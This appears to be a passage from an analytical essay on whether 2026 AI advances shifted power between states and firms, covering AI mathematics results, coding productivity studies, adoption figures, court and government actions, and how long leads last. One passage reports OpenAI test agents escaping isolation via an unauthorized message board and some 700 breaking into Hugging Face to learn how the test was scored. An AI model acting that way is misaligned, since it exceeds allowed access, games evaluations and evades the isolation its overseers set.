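The evidence for a jump is clearest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

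Some of the solved problems were famous. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) how OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. In late November, AI systems settled a question open since the late 1970s by proving VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

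We have no good series of earlier results for calculating this jump in years. A count of solved problems would mean little because they differ so much in difficulty. Still, a system that in two months settles several questions specialists had spent decades on is far above any trend a forecaster could have drawn from the field's past.

These results also reached their users unusually fast, because a correct proof can be used without building a factory or retraining an army. About 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). With that code, a computer can confirm a proof much faster than Japan's government recognized what had happened at Hiroshima, which took up to two and a half days.

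But a theorem gives its owner no obvious power over another state. Most of these results concern what computers can or cannot do in principle, and OpenAI published them openly. A large jump in one field can happen without any strategic change. The same ability might matter more if it extended to designing weapons or breaking codes, where success depends on more than a correct argument and the owner would have reason to keep its results secret.

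### From code to products

Software is the best place to watch a gain in AI capability spread through an economy, because AI is good at writing code and companies keep detailed records. That gain shrinks at almost every step as it spreads.

The gains from AI shrink even inside the companies that build it. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates from this that coding assistants more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Kwa assumes that code is as good and concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the estimate. Researchers who can write code instantly still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

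Managers can force some changes through quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later had to undo did not rise.

The company then ran short of people to check the work. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Changes written by AI waited longer for review than others by the same developer in the same month, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change. They received more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so poor quality does not seem to explain the delay. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve many changes.

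This supports part of Aschenbrenner's view, since AI helped clear a bottleneck that AI had created. It also fits Horowitz's view that organizations have to change their procedures to benefit from a new technology. This organization did so fairly quickly, but its managers had ordered the change, and mistakes in its software could presumably be undone. An army might be much slower to let an AI approve its own work.

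AI can increase coding much more than it increases the software people use. A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, the amount of coding behind each release more than doubled.

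The two studies are consistent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work through to public releases and downloads, while He and colleagues counted proposed changes inside one company. Some of the extra coding may have made each release better, which a count of releases would miss. But the number of downloads depends on what people want and how much time they have, which faster programming does not change.

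### How many businesses use AI

AI adoption across the economy is broad but still shallow. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it every day.

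Profits have changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. The survey asked only whether there was any effect, so the effect could have grown at companies that already had one.

Some of the delay in adoption may be due to the limits of the models rather than to the firms. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate its staff's jobs. If such limits are slowing adoption, its current pace is weak evidence of how fast firms would take up an AI that could do the whole job, which is the case Aschenbrenner has in mind.

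These figures are what Narayanan, Kapoor and Ding would expect, but they are not yet strong evidence for the slow view. Ding's theory concerns decades, and the models that can do a day's skilled work on their own are very new. The figures do show that the capability gains of 2025 and early 2026 had not transformed the American economy by the end of 2026.

### How governments responded

Governments took months to respond to AI in 2026, and most of their actions concerned domestic companies.

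| Date in 2026 | Step | Who acted on whom |
|---|---|---|
| August | A federal court in California rules against one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic | An American court on the American government |
| 25 September | An appeals court upholds a parallel measure | An American court on an American company |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over its agents' break-in | A US state on an American company |
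| 19 November | A rule on the remote use of advanced chips takes effect | The American government on foreign data centers and their Chinese customers |

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

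In its suit against OpenAI, California calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). The suit came 108 to 138 days after the break-in, depending on which day in July one counts from. The Japanese government took just over eight days to surrender after Hiroshima. The comparison is a little unfair, since Japan faced further bombing, while California faced no such threat and its lawsuit has to persuade a court. But it shows how long an official response can take when a new capability causes harm and no one faces an immediate deadline.

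Unlike a weapon under its owner's control, the agents in this incident acted against OpenAI's wishes, and the company faced an investigation and a lawsuit as a result. A company or state whose systems behave like this might hesitate to use them against a rival.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best recent evidence on how a government obtains a privately owned capability. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

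In August a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a designation under another law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

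The owner of one of the most capable models had set conditions on its use, and the government responded by treating the company as a danger instead of taking it over. One would expect private ownership to cause this kind of delay. The delay may not have deprived the military of much, though, since other companies also sell advanced models. In a war, the government might also act faster and use powers that it did not use in this dispute.

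This evidence doesn't show what AI has done on the battlefield. Armed forces keep the performance of their systems secret, and a drone strike depends on intelligence, crews and ammunition as well as software. The legal record can show when a dispute over military use took place, but not whether that use brought any military success.

### The rule on remote chips

Only the chip rule directly concerns power between states. American rules had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers in other countries. From 19 November these data centers need a license for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

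The rule could matter a good deal. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

But the rule doesn't fit well with the claim that better AI brings power over rivals. The United States can impose it because American companies design the chips, and could have done so even if their AI models were mediocre. The rule also doesn't require the Chinese government to do anything. Whatever that government decides, Chinese companies will find it harder to catch up. In that respect, the rule is more like the attempt to control uranium after 1945 than the bombing of Japan.

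The American government acted to preserve a lead before anyone had shown that the lead was decisive. Leaders may respond to what they expect AI to become, as Mueller warned. A rival that expects the same thing could see the rule as a reason to hurry.

### How companies responded to one another

AI companies reacted to one another within days. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures partly to propose that companies slow down together by adopting common limits on loss and other measures. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures. Kaplan published them on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI's post, and said he was eager to work on shared measures.

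Kaplan also described drawbacks to a limit on pretraining. According to Lorica's summary, it would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

The American government had some part in this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the discussion could advance the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to set safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Such disclosure is unusual for the leader in a race. Manhattan Project officials, for example, kept even the number of bombs secret from most of their own government.

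Published measurements could raise or lower the risk of war. They reduce uncertainty about what a rival is doing, but they could also help a lagging state see that its position is about to collapse.

### How long leads last

Leads among American companies have been short. OpenAI moved ahead after accelerating in 2024, but nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic has since overtaken it. Google fell behind during 2026, then recovered with a single new model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on 30 September this model scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, equal to GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model of the same class, more than seven months older, had scored 30.

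The ECI shows a similar pattern. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. According to Mantell and Stewart, Gemini's score put it closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day, 23 November, according to Aaronson.

The gap to China is longer, but still much shorter than the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted 49 months. The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Mantell and Stewart report that on cybersecurity the best open-weight model scores about the same as the leading closed models did six or seven months earlier.

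Falling costs help the followers. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability costs about a quarter as much after six and a half months. Some costs have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

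Small companies can benefit too. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, using about a fiftieth of the computing power and around $500,000. Magic then spent about $4 million on a larger model that predicted text better than any base model available for download. It estimates that the usual methods would have cost more than $100 million.

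### Why the public gap may understate a lead

The gap between public models is an imperfect guide to who is ahead, for three reasons. The first is that rivals can study or copy the models a company sells but may know little about those it keeps back. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, and the model that solved the mathematics problems in October was also unreleased. Gemini 4 Argon was available only to selected users when it first appeared.

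Cheaper AI also helps whoever owns the most computers. If the cost of a task falls 13-fold for everyone, a country with ten times as many chips as its rival can still run ten times as many copies. This would matter most for work that improves with more copies, such as searching software for weaknesses. A follower could then match the leader's best model and still be able to do far less with it.

IAPS points out that a lead of a given number of months represents more progress when AI develops faster. If AI now develops seven times as fast as before, a gap of six and a half months equals nearly four years of progress at the old rate. A government that believed progress had sped up this much would not find the gap reassuring. So far, though, the followers seem to have sped up along with the leaders, because otherwise the gap in months would have grown.

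### A larger jump, or a war

A much larger jump could still come soon. Cotra points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, with each improvement in AI speeding up the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The evidence from 2026 can't rule this out, because it comes from models that still need people for much of the work, and the delays were partly delays in human work. An AI that could do all of a company's research would remove some of these delays, but courts, voters and foreign governments would still take time.

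The period is also too short to distinguish between two of the main possibilities, that AI will alter the balance of power slowly and that it will never alter it much. In either case, the record at the end of 2026 should show little change. Nobody looking at navies ten months after Britain finished the aircraft carrier HMS *Argus* would have seen much change either.

Downes and Glaser would expect a new capability to be most coercive under conditions that do not exist in peacetime. In 2026 a government that feared a rival's AI could wait for a cheaper copy. It might also make a quiet concession, which neither side would have any reason to announce.
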